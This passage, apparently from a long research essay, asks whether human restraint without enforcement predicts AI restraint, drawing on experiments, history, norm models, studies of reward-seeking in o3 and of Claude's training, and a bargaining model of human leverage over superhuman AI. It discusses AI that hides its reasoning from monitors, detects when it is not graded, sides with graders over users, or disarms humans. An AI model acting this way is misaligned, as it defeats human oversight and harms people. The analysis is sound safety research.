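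Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) concluded, more hopefully, that power amplifies the traits people already have. They asked students how much they cared about being a moral person, then had some write about a time when they had power and others about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning a prize, but if the students together took too many, nobody would win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, however much they cared about being moral. Among those who had written about power, students who cared less about being moral took about 7.5 points and those who cared more took about 5.5.

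If that is right, the effect of power depends on who gets it, and giving it to the right people makes things better. But remembering power for a few minutes is very different from having it. The leaders in the Bendahan experiments controlled real payments to other people, and even the honest ones became more corrupt. Those experiments seem a better guide to the effects of lasting power.

Another reason to be careful with the DeCelles result is that one of the best-known findings from similar experiments failed to replicate. Many studies of power ask people to recall an experience of it. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who recalled having power became worse at seeing things from another person's perspective. *Many Labs 3* (2016) repeated one of their experiments with around 3,000 people and did not find the effect. This doesn't show that the DeCelles result is wrong,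 but we should be less confident in it because it comes from a similar experiment with only about a hundred students.

Other famous results have also failed to replicate. In 2010 Dana Carney and colleagues reported that holding an expansive pose for two minutes raised testosterone and made people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people, nearly five times as many, and found that the pose made people report feeling more powerful but did not affect their hormones or their choices.

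The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is probably the most widely cited evidence that power makes ordinary people cruel, but its guards were partly following instructions, so their cruelty is poor evidence of what people do when they are free to choose. Philip Zimbardo assigned students to be guards or prisoners and stopped after six days because the guards had become abusive. Thibault Le Texier (2019) found in the archives that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and what results they wanted. When Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher set up a similar prison for the BBC without such coaching, the guards were uneasy about using their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. The two experiments differed in too many ways for the second to refute the first.

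### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

No experimenter can give someone unlimited power over millions of people, so evidence about extreme power has to come from history. But tyrants usually differ from other rulers in character as well as power, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing how the same ruler behaved with different degrees of power.

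Leopold II became king of the Belgians in 1865. Belgium's constitution required a minister to countersign his official acts, and parliament controlled the budget. During his reign Belgium extended the vote to all adult men and restricted child labour in factories. In 1885 the European powers recognised him as sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium. He never went there, and ruled it by decree as something close to private property.

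His officials claimed most of the land for the state and forced villagers to collect wild rubber. Soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in enough, and burned villages that resisted. Officers wanted proof that their men had not wasted ammunition, so soldiers cut the hands off people they had shot, and sometimes off people who were still alive. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, and historians disagree about how many people died of violence, hunger and disease. Many estimates run into the millions.

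Leopold II presided over reform in Belgium and terror in the Congo at the same time. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain the difference by whose support he needed. In Belgium he could do very little without ministers and a parliament that answered to voters, while in the Congo he needed only officials and soldiers, whom he could pay with rubber revenue.

Leopold's power was not the only difference between Belgium and the Congo. He lived thousands of miles from the Congo and dealt with it through reports and accounts, so he never had to watch a soldier cut off a hand. Many Europeans of his time also regarded Africans as inferior, so he might have treated Belgians less cruelly even if he had owned Belgium outright. Worldwide demand for rubber in the 1890s also gave him a temptation he did not face at home.

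A comparison with France makes it even harder to blame absolute rule alone. Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), reports that France used much the same system of forced labour in its rubber territories nearby, and that the population there may have fallen by a similar proportion. France was a republic whose voters could punish their government, but they did not use that power to protect Africans, who had no vote. The people of both territories lacked leverage over those who ruled them.

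We also know about Leopold because he was so terrible, so his case can show that a constrained ruler may do dreadful things once he is free of constraints, but not how often that happens. A fair test would list every ruler who was constrained in one place and nearly absolute in another, and compare how each of them behaved. Some were probably much milder, and we hear less about them because their stories don't serve as warnings.

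Leopold was not completely free of constraints in the Congo either, since others had enough power to hurt him. Missionaries published photographs of mutilated children, the journalist E. D. Morel organised a campaign, and the British government sent a consul to investigate. Under this pressure, Belgium took the territory from him in 1908, more than twenty years after his rule began and too late for many of his victims.

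### Rulers and their helpers

Every human ruler is vulnerable because nobody can govern a country alone. In an essay on the principles of government, Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards like men, by their opinion. A tyrant's soldiers can refuse an order or turn their guns on him, so he has to keep them fed and paid, and persuade enough of them that they are better off with him than with a rival.

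In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik (2012) counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as ministers and army officers removed 205 of them, about two thirds, while popular uprisings removed only 32. Dictators therefore have most to fear from the insiders they depend on, whom they also treat best.

A dictator who depends on others in this way can still be brutal to everyone else. Stalin's officials could in principle have removed him, and millions of people still died under his rule. But we have never observed a person who needed nobody. A leader considering a monstrous order has to consider whether anyone will carry it out, and we cannot tell how many such orders rulers never gave because they doubted it. The historical record may therefore understate what some people would do with complete freedom. No human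 has been in the position of an AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials itself.

### Counting people and counting harm

Restraint fell in nearly all of these cases when enforcement went away, sometimes by half and sometimes to almost nothing. The size of the effect also depends on what we count, as an imaginary example from Andenaes shows. In a city with a million men, abolishing the penalty for rape raises the number of rapes from a hundred a year to a thousand. A psychologist could rightly say that the law hardly mattered, because at least 999,000 men still do not commit rape, while a police chief could rightly say that it mattered enormously, because there are ten times as many rapes.

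Only the psychologist's figure bears on the argument from human moderation. The worry was that people with dangerous values behave well only because others can punish them. Fear of punishment does not explain the restraint of the Japanese diplomats, or of people who left another player's earnings alone when they could have taken them in secret. Their behaviour supports the hopeful view, at least for temptations of that size.

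The police chief's figure matters more for the danger. In a city of a million people, a thousand offenders do limited damage because each of them controls very little. If a single AI had most of the power, the outcome would depend on whether that AI behaved well, even if the great majority of similar minds would have. We can't estimate the odds from human rates, since an AI is not a random draw from a human population. But the human cases do show that people who behave alike under enforcement can behave very differently without it, and that their earlier conduct is a poor guide to how each of them will then behave.

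## How enforcement by others becomes inner restraint, and whether training does the same for AI

New York City could not punish the Japanese diplomats who parked there legally, but they had grown up among people who could. Past enforcement may have left them with a restraint that no longer depended on it. If training can do the same for an AI, the AI might stay moderate even after it becomes too powerful for anyone to punish, and the objection from peers would be much weaker.

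*How we learn social norms* suggests that a new norm may become part of a person's moral values, her belief about what most people do, or a default she falls back on when she is unsure. Any of these forms of internalised restraint would keep her honest on an ordinary day without surveillance. The default is presumably the weakest, because she will drop it once she sees a good reason to do something else.

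### An aversion to stealing the silver

In *Ethical Inhibitions* (October 2008), Yudkowsky asks why people have a feeling that stops them from stealing even when they think nobody is looking. Fear of getting caught ought to be enough, and sociopaths seem to manage with only that. He tentatively suggests that our ancestors underestimated the odds of getting caught. A theft leaves more traces than the thief can foresee, so people who stole whenever it looked safe were caught often enough to lose more than they gained, and those who felt that they must not steal did better.

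The economist Robin Hanson objected that evolution could have corrected the mistake by raising people's estimate of the odds of getting caught, which seems much simpler than building a moral sense. Both solutions would usually produce the same conduct. Suppose the silver is worth 10, the punishment is a loss of 100, and the real chance of getting caught is 20%. Stealing isn't worth it, because the expected loss is 20. But a thief who puts the chance at 5% expects to lose only 5, so she steals. Multiplying all her estimates by four would stop her, and so would an aversion to stealing that feels as bad as losing 15.

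A thief who is certain that nobody will ever find out expects no punishment, so she takes the silver if all that has changed is her estimate of the risk. If she has developed an aversion to stealing, she still leaves it alone, which is why only the aversion counts as internalised restraint.

Yudkowsky replied that mutations do not easily encode knowledge. We fear snakes, for example, without an inborn belief that they are more dangerous than they look. Another reader pointed out that a general fear of getting caught would handicap a man raiding an enemy camp, but an aversion to breaking his own tribe's rules would not. A third noted that a feeling can match the seriousness of the offence. Killing someone may be easier to hide than stealing from him, but people feel worse about it, which makes sense if the penalty is heavier. The last two replies seem better than the first because they explain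 what the feeling can do that a higher estimate of the risk of getting caught cannot.

Nobody can measure how well Pleistocene thieves judged their chances, so the hypothesis remains a plausible guess. Some of the essay's readers did not recognise the feeling, and one said it mostly faded when punishment was impossible.

If Yudkowsky is right, though, the aversion makes up for people's poor predictions of when they will be caught. In *seq rerun ethical inhibitions*, a later discussion of the essay, a reader argues that the aversion would have disappeared if our ancestors had learned to predict this well. An AI that predicted detection accurately would gain nothing from such an aversion, so there is no particular reason to expect one to develop in training that rewards only results. Developers might be able to recreate the ancestral pressure by regularly catching a model in acts it had expected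 to go undetected. But this would work only as long as they were better at catching the model than it was at predicting when they would.

### Models of how norms become motives

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that people evolved a conscience for the good of the group. He argues that a trait that reduces the number of offspring its bearer has by 3% will not spread under realistic conditions, even if groups where everyone has it do twice as well. Restraint therefore has to benefit the individual somehow, and one obvious way is by helping her avoid punishment by her peers.

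Gavrilets and Richerson simulated this in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017). Their simulated people could contribute to a joint effort and punish those who did not. At first they cared only about material payoffs, but mutations could make them value following a norm for its own sake. This capacity evolved under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when norms required people to punish free riders than when they required only contributing. Most individuals ended up caring moderately about norms. In some simulations, a few would make any sacrifice for their group, and a few were unaffected by norms.

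A later extension of the model, *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, uses groups of 16 people who have more than 40 opportunities for collective action during their lives. The simulations support the view that peer enforcement helped shape human character, but only by showing that it could have. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* also notes that the simulations assume people could already learn norms by reinforcement.

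The same article describes another route to inner restraint. Suppose a band survives by sharing meat. A hunter who can tell what others are thinking should prefer a partner who likes sharing to one who shares because people are watching, since the second will stop when no one is looking. People who really liked sharing would then find better partners. But motives are hard to see and easy to fake, so a hunter can rely only on signals that an insincere partner would not find worth giving. Peers who can judge only conduct put much less pressure on motives.

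A model by Gavrilets also shows how enforcement could change a person within her lifetime. *Modelling social norms* sets out the equations. In a simplified version, a person chooses how much to contribute, x, to maximise

material payoff − ½A(x − y)² − ½B(x − z)²,

where y is what she thinks she ought to contribute and z is what she believes her peers think she ought to. A is how much it bothers her to fall short of her own standard, and B is how much their disapproval bothers her. After each round, her own standard moves part of the way towards what she has just done, because people tend to bring their attitudes into line with their conduct.

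Suppose contributions run from 0 to 1, contributing costs her 0.2 per unit, and A and B are both 1. Her own standard, y, is 0.2, and her peers expect 1. She then contributes (0.2 + 1 − 0.2)/2, or 0.5, but would contribute nothing without her peers. Her standard rises to match her conduct, which raises her conduct further, until both settle at 0.8. If her peers then stop watching, B falls to 0, but she still contributes y − 0.2, or 0.6, because enforcement has raised her own standard.

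But the restraint does not last. She now contributes a little less than she thinks right, and her standard falls toward what she actually does. If it closes a tenth of the gap each round, she will contribute nothing after 30 rounds. With twice the temptation, she would start by contributing 0.4 and reach zero after ten rounds. With no temptation, her standard would never fall.

These numbers are invented, and the full model includes influences that could slow the decline, such as the example of people who still contribute and an authority that promotes contributing. In *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, Gavrilets (2021) predicts that in the long run a group's average behaviour depends largely on the balance between material payoffs and the values the authority promotes. If that is right, inner restraint needs continued reinforcement whenever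 it lowers a person's material payoff.

### Twenty minutes of good or bad incentives

Peysakhovich and Rand, in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether incentives can create habits that outlast them. They had 96 people play about fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in one of two environments. In the first, a pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another round together, far above the 0.25 needed to sustain cooperation. In the second, the chance was 1/8 and the temptation to defect was larger, which raised the threshold to 0.4, so cooperation could not last. Everyone then played several anonymous games once each, with no chance of meeting a partner again.

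People from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7% of their money in the dictator game, while people from the other environment gave 9.5%. They also returned more to partners who had trusted them with money, 33.7% compared with 22.1%. The first stage took less than twenty minutes, and Peysakhovich and Rand adjusted the starting payments so that people from the cooperative environment did not finish it richer.

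These dictators may have based their giving only on guesses about what sort of people their recipients were, because the recipients had come through the same first stage. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans and told the dictators that their recipients had not taken part in it. The dictators gave 27.4% after the cooperative environment and 16.5% after the other. The replication also matters because the original experiment had only six sessions, each assigned as a whole to one environment or the other.

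Among the 31 participants who correctly solved three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, the earlier games made no clear difference to how much they gave. One puzzle was to work out how long a patch of mould takes to cover half a loaf if it doubles every day and covers the whole loaf in twelve days. (The answer is eleven days.) Peysakhovich and Rand think that habits work as a shortcut, and that people who stop to think notice when a habit no longer benefits them. Thirty-one people are too few to rule out a real effect, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment, on punishment.

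If this is right, training good habits into an AI may not be enough when the AI reasons at length before it acts, because such an AI may resemble the people who solved the puzzles. It would need restraint that lasts when it thinks things through, and a habit formed by incentives may not last.

The experiment had no group that skipped the first stage, so we can't tell whether good incentives made people kinder or bad ones made them meaner. Peysakhovich and Rand expect Americans to behave by default much like people from the cooperative environment. The average dictator in other experiments gives 28%, which fits this expectation. So their results may mostly show how quickly bad incentives wear down restraint people already had.

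Habits also fade. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two studies in which people played first under incentives that supported cooperation and then under incentives that did not. In the second phase, cooperation soon fell from its initial level to a very low one. They argue that life outside the laboratory keeps renewing the habit, because most of our dealings are with people we will meet again, and that we then extend the habit to the occasional anonymous stranger.

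Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether enforcement builds inner restraint at all. In an experiment by Iris Bohnet and Yael Baytelman, described by Peysakhovich and Rand, adding punishment or repetition made people more trusting almost entirely by changing what they expected of others. If anything, it reduced the trust they showed for its own sake. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, compared rewards and punishments in a public goods game and then withdrew them. Monetary fines produced the highest contributions while they were in force. Contributions stayed up for a while after any of the incentives ended, but the effects of rewards lasted much longer than those of sanctions. Peers may therefore build inner restraint more by rewarding people than by punishing them, in which case the threat of retaliation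 matters less than premise 2 suggests.

### Whether enforcement needs people who already care

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes traces people's willingness to uphold norms for their own sake to a part of the brain's reward system that he calls Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when they notice that someone is paying attention to them and feels good. It also responds when they only imagine what that person would think of them. Someone who saves up for a car feels proud of the plan today, and Byrnes thinks this pride keeps her saving more than the distant prospect of the car does. People can also feel proud of their honesty when they are alone, and of standing up to a cheat.

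When most people feel this pride, enforcement becomes practical. In a village of 100 where 99 uphold the norms, the 99 share the work of dealing with one offender. If only 20 uphold them, each has four offenders to deal with, and the offenders can join forces.

If enforcement depends on people who already care about norms, it cannot be the only reason they care. Matthew Barnett, with whom Byrnes worked out much of this argument, gives more of the credit to incentives. Byrnes's figure of 99% seems too high if it means people who would keep a norm however strong the temptation. When nobody could punish them, many players took money from strangers if the rules let them, and some countries' diplomats ignored parking rules. The figure is more believable if it means people who care about norms to some degree but will break them when the temptation is large enough.

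Causation probably runs in both directions. In their second experiment, with 122 people, Peysakhovich and Rand let participants pay to punish someone who had been selfish towards a third person. Those from the cooperative environment punished selfish acts more and targeted them more precisely, so good enforcement had made people more willing to enforce. People from the other environment may also have punished high contributors more, but the evidence was too weak to rely on.

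Cases where enforcement disappeared for a few minutes or a few years therefore probably understate what it contributes in the long run. After a generation without enforcement, many people who would otherwise have upheld the norms for their own sake might never have learned to.

How well the desire for approval restrains people also depends on whose approval they imagine. One reader of Byrnes's essay reports replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character they chose. The reader had been too selfless, and soon began to feel proud of selfish acts. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how someone might keep the feeling of a conscience while changing which acts feel right. An AI able to modify itself could presumably do this much more thoroughly.

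### Other ways to do the work of kindness

An AI could take part in social life during training and still learn something other than kindness. In *niceness is unnatural*, Soares says that kindness helped our ancestors have children, presumably by making it easier to form alliances. An AI might get the same benefit without caring about anybody, by having a record of honesty, having a mind that others can read, or merging with its allies.

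Human empathy may also depend on how our minds happen to be built. Soares finds it plausible that we understand other people with the same machinery we use to understand ourselves, so that imagining someone else's pain sets off something like our own. A mind that represented other people in a separate format might predict their pain accurately without feeling anything similar.

Even an AI that learned some kindness might discard it. Soares imagines an AI that is kind only to people it can see on camera, and that notices this is inconsistent. A person in that position might conclude that she should also care about distant strangers, but the AI might just as well conclude that its kindness was a quirk and remove it.

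A reviewer of work on shard theory, which treats a mind's values as many separate impulses that training has built up in particular contexts, gave a good reply. The reviewer agreed that niceness will not appear by default and that repeating our ancestors' selection would be hopeless, but thought that engineers could study how human minds work now and build in the features that matter. If empathy needs shared machinery for understanding oneself and others, engineers should build that. The reviewer also thought that an AI which already valued altruism, and endorsed valuing it, would try to resolve its inner conflicts without destroying that value.

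This reply moves the problem from evolution to engineering, where progress is at least possible. It does not show that anybody knows how to do the engineering, and Byrnes says researchers have not worked out how Approval Reward works even in humans. The reviewer also accepts that it is hard to establish a value firmly enough for an AI to endorse it. Soares thinks an AI may never come to value kindness for its own sake if it first finds better ways to get the benefits that kindness brought it.

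### Restraint borrowed from people

Language models may not need to evolve restraint, because they learn by predicting what people write. Byrnes considered this possibility in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He says an AI can do impressive things either by imitating people who do them or by pursuing an outcome and searching for actions that bring it about. An AI that imitates people is not ruthless by default, since most of the people it imitates aren't, but one that searches is, because a search uses any means that work. A system rewarded for never being seen to lie learns to avoid getting caught lying.

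Byrnes expects the first kind of system to give way to the second. He asks us to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find whole new sciences, like those people have created since the Stone Age. To get there, the models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and Byrnes argues that they would need some measure of success to decide which ideas to keep, or errors would pile up. The more they learned from that measure, the less what they had absorbed from people would count. He doubts that language models can do this at all, but thinks any system that can will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

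Several readers objected. One thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep an AI good by continuing to train its character while it learned. If a tenth of its new training is about character, that share stays at a tenth however long training lasts. This answers the claim that human influence must dwindle to nothing, but whether a tenth is enough when the other nine tenths reward results would depend on how often good character and good results conflict. The same reader pointed out that people interpret new experiences through the values they already hold, so learning often strengthens those values.

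Another said that humans pursue goals well enough to build a civilisation without being ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and takes this as a sign that a safe design probably exists. But evolution gave people social drives that nobody yet knows how to give an AI, and he concedes that they might work only in someone who grows up with a human body among other people.

A third objection comes closest to the question of peers. Humans evolved among others who were constantly checking whether they were trustworthy, and most of us did not become sociopaths. The objection is that training may do the same for AI, with equally capable AI systems as judges. An AI that looked for chances to cheat might do worse than an honest one if such chances were rare and the penalties heavy. Being committed is also the easiest way to seem committed, because an AI that was pretending would have to keep up two versions of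 events.

Byrnes answers that a ruthless AI can behave honestly whenever honesty is to its advantage. It then scores at least as well as an honest AI, so judges who see only conduct cannot favour the honest one. He also doesn't think it is hard to keep up two versions of events, since we switch easily between discussing the plot of a television series and its actors. Lying tires most people because it upsets them, but it would not upset a sociopath. He fears that if the judges could read an AI's thoughts and penalised bad ones, the AI would learn to hide them.

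This argument seems right about what a perfect schemer could do. But it assumes that the AI can already tell when honesty benefits it, and an AI early in training often can't. For such an AI, a habit of honesty may be the simplest way to score well, much as an aversion to theft was the simplest way for Yudkowsky's bad forecasters to do well. The disagreement is about whether the habit survives once the AI is capable enough to score well without it.

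### Evidence from trained models

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues studied older versions of Claude, a model made by Anthropic. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested it in fictional dilemmas where the model itself could misbehave. Its misbehaviour on this test fell to about zero. Learning to give advice had changed how the model acted, a transfer comparable to the one from repeated games to single ones in *Habits of Virtue*. Training models on stories about AI systems that behaved well also helped, as did training them on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and the reasons for them.

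Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The models seem to have learned which answers that kind of question called for. So explaining why something is wrong may produce broader restraint than correcting one act at a time, which is mostly what peers do when they punish. The result is encouraging, but a fictional dilemma is very different from a real chance to escape human control. An AI that could seize power might also have much better reasons to abandon the restraint it had learned.

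In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues looked for the opposite tendency. They tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then compared which side it took. The later versions sided with the grader more.

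This design tells motives apart, much as cancelling a club treasurer's audit would. A model that had come to care about its users would have kept acting in their interests when the grader's wishes changed. The trend is what Byrnes would predict, and it weakens the hope that rewarding good conduct will produce good motives by itself. But it comes from one run that left out the training developers use to prevent this, so it doesn't show how a finished model would behave.

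Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave a more general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's summary, not an experiment, but it comes from the company that ran the most encouraging experiment. The summary and the experiment are compatible if broad restraint is possible but most attempts fail to produce it. For the argument from human moderation, this means that restraint without peers is a realistic goal for AI, but we should not assume a given model has it because it behaves well in familiar settings.

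### How a grader differs from a peer

Training resembles enforcement by neighbours in that the grader imposes something like sanctions. When a model gets a low score, training changes it so that it is less likely to do the same thing again.

A fine deters a person who remembers it and wants to avoid another, but a low score can change a model that doesn't remember the score or expect another. Training is closer to the slow formation of habits, or to evolution, than to the threat of retaliation. It starts to work as a threat only when the model has learned that graders exist and has come to care what they think. The model then has a reason to please the grader and to find out when nobody is grading.

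The balance of power is different as well. A grader can alter the model, but the model can neither punish the grader nor refuse to deal with it. The two will never meet later as equals who need something from each other. A child is in a similar position with a strict parent, but also plays with other children, who will stop playing if the child cheats. The child can do the same to them. A typical grading process doesn't teach a model that it gains from the goodwill of those it could harm.

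A grader also loses nothing when the model cheats. A shopkeeper who finds the till short has a strong reason to investigate, and may continue for weeks. A grader scores the work it is given and moves on, so a fraud that looks like good work earns a good score. Byrnes illustrates this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when the owner notices that it has followed a rule. He expects the robot to end up wanting its owner to *notice* it following rules, without taking any pride in following them.

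Human peers see only conduct too, yet most people come to care about more than appearances. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, which responds to what we think as well as what we do. If he is right, more realistic graders would not be enough, because the AI would still lack Approval Reward. If ordinary habit is the main cause, a grader might teach restraint nearly as well as a neighbour does. *Habits of Virtue* cannot decide between these explanations, because everyone it studied already had a human brain. The results from o3 fit Byrnes's explanation better, but the transfer from giving advice to behaving well suggests that a model trained on human writing may have absorbed something that reinforcement alone would not have taught it.

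Developers can make graders somewhat more like peers by investigating a sample of the model's work long after it is finished, and by hiding tests among real tasks so that the model can't tell them apart. They could also have the model work repeatedly with partners who remember how it treated them and can refuse to help. All of this becomes harder as the model gets better at recognising when it is in training.

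A trained model has an advantage over people in that its good habits cannot wear away through disuse once developers stop training it. The woman whose peers stopped watching lost her restraint because her standard kept adjusting to her conduct, whereas a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed after training. A new situation may still reveal that a habit was narrower than it looked. The protection also ends if the AI keeps learning after release, and then it matters a great deal what the new learning rewards and whether anyone can still change it.

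## What leverage humans would keep over a far more capable AI

Developers can retrain today's models, refuse to release them or switch them off. This leverage would shrink if an AI became so capable that it had little to gain or fear from people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that reciprocity makes sense for an AI only while people can benefit it. An AI about as capable as a person might get enough in return for helping people, but a far more capable one probably would not. People often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which can do little for them. Hendrycks thinks AIs might well exchange favours among themselves and leave people out.

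People may also miss some worthwhile trades with ravens because nobody can explain an offer to a raven or hold it to a promise. People and AI systems can already discuss terms in detail, so comparing people to ravens may exaggerate how soon cooperation would end. Still, negotiating helps only those who have something to offer.

Hendrycks also imagines how people might give their leverage away. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, and they stop checking its work after months without a mistake. AI agents come to run power grids and financial systems. People could still switch them off, but they would lose electricity and banking. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt people more than putting up with the harm the AI does, as in the case of the superintelligence that could trade or steal.

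### What an AI would pay for human help

Mohseni's bargaining model specifies more exactly when an AI would still have a selfish reason to treat people well. People and the AI divide one unit of resources, with people getting a share x and the AI getting 1 − x. The AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources. It works at full productivity only if people get at least x̄, the share that sustains the human labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. If they get less, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of its full level. θ measures the AI's independence and ranges from 0, where it can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it does not need them.

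The payoff to people is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI can raise s by giving people better technology, and they can then reach 0.632 with a smaller share. Mohseni calls that share x_h, and with this payoff it equals 1/s. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, x_h is 0.2. People would then be as well off as before with a fifth of the resources.

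An AI that does not care about people gives them resources only to keep up its own output. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces κθ. If it gives people a share x that is at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). Cooperating benefits the AI as long as x is less than 1 − θ, and people end up better off than before AI only if x is more than x_h. A deal can achieve both only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

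Suppose x̄ is 0.05 and x_h is 0.2. People can then gain only if θ is below 0.8. If the AI could produce 90% of its output without them, it would offer them at most a tenth of the resources, leaving them with about 62% of their earlier payoff.

The AI's capability does not appear in this condition, because greater capability raises its gains from cooperating and from working alone in the same proportion. An AI a million times as capable as humans would still give something in return for their help if it would lose most of its output without it. Ravens have little leverage over people, more because people can do almost everything they want without them than because people are much cleverer.

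Some economists expect people to remain useful because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can do in one hour of computing the accounts that take a human bookkeeper ten hours, and could otherwise spend that hour on research worth $1,000. Each hour the bookkeeper works saves the AI a tenth of an hour, worth $100. The AI therefore gains by paying her anything less than $100 an hour, even though it is better at accounts than she is.

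But this assumes that the AI cannot turn the resources the bookkeeper lives on into more computing. If the land and energy that support her for an hour could instead run computers that produce $150 of research, the AI does better by taking the land and energy. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues from comparative advantage but accepts this exception. In the model, comparative advantage shows only that θ is less than 1. For people to be as well off as before, their help must also be worth more to the AI than the share they need.

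### Who gets paid

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Their disagreement point, which is what they get if bargaining fails, can be much worse than life before AI, because they might lose a war or the AI might outbid them for land, energy and materials. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give people only enough to keep them working or enough to match their disagreement point, whichever is higher. If a breakdown would cost people half of what they had before AI, they could end up with half, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. Both sides would still prefer that deal to none.

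Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they would have been without each other, but an AI with no concern for people agreed to such a division in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges of settings, so they are not probabilities, but they show that being useful to such an AI is often not enough to get it to agree to a division that benefits both sides.

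Competition between AIs for human workers would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ, because at that point the winning AI gains nothing from the partnership. But if an AI can buy the same input from several identical groups of people, the groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. To get more, a group needs to control something the AI cannot get elsewhere.

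Advanced chips might be such a thing, but then whoever controls the chips would have the leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control what the AI depends on. They stay better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI does not care about them. The other 95% need a very caring AI to stay better off even when θ is only 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and loses more if bargaining fails. This assumption is reasonable, but it means we cannot use the example to estimate how large the gap would really be.

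### When people can only threaten

People might also have leverage because they can hurt the AI. Let γ be the cost they can impose on it if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. An AI that doesn't care about people will then leave them better off than before only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The two kinds of leverage add together. If θ is 0.9 and x_h is 0.2, the AI's dependence on people is not enough to protect them, but a γ of 0.15 would be enough when added to it. Once θ reaches 1, only the threat is left, and γ has to be greater than x_h, so in this example people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's potential output.

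Mohseni expects γ, the share of an AI's output that people can destroy, to fall as AI becomes more capable, because the same damage is a smaller part of a larger output. If people can destroy 3 units, γ is 0.3 when the AI's output, κ, is 10, but only 0.03 when κ is 100. Similarly, in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, punishment became ineffective while it still hurt the people punished.

Some human threats, however, could do more damage as the AI's output grew. If people could cut the power to half of its data centres, they could destroy about half of its output, however efficiently it used its hardware. So γ need not fall just because κ rises. It falls if the AI learns to protect its hardware, spreads it to places that people cannot reach, or finds other ways to produce.

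Peace based only on a threat would also be uneasy. An AI that got nothing from people would do better if they were gone, so it would always have a reason to look for a way to disarm them. Hobbes thought that people who can hurt each other have a reason to strike first, and a threat alone would not remove that reason.

### How much care would have to replace leverage

If an AI no longer needs people and they can no longer hurt it, it must care about them to some extent, or they will be worse off than before whenever it wants what they have. Mohseni represents alignment by a number α between 0 and 1. The AI tries to maximise

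(1 − α) × its own output + α × the human payoff.

At θ = 1, giving people the share they need costs the AI κx_h of its own output and provides people with a payoff of 0.632. The AI prefers this to giving them nothing only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × κx_h, which means that

α > κx_h/(κx_h + 0.632).

This is the least alignment that could be enough. An AI with almost all the bargaining power needs somewhat more alignment, because it will stop giving once the next bit of resources is worth more to its own goal than to its concern for people. The table applies Mohseni's formulas to four invented cases.

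| Capability κ | Productivity in human hands s | Share people need x_h | Lower bound on α | α needed if the AI has almost all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The value of 0.97 depends on the units in which we measure the AI's output and the human payoff, so it doesn't mean that an AI has to be "97% good". Nobody knows how to measure α in a real system either. The trend is more informative. If capability grows and the productivity of resources in human hands does not, the required alignment approaches 1. If both grow tenfold, as in the last row, the required alignment doesn't change.

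Care for a measurable stand-in counts for less than care for people themselves, which matters because graders can reward only what they can measure. Suppose α is 0.97, but half of what the AI cares about on our behalf stays the same whatever happens to us. In the model, the AI then behaves as if α were about 0.94, which is below the lower bound in the second row.

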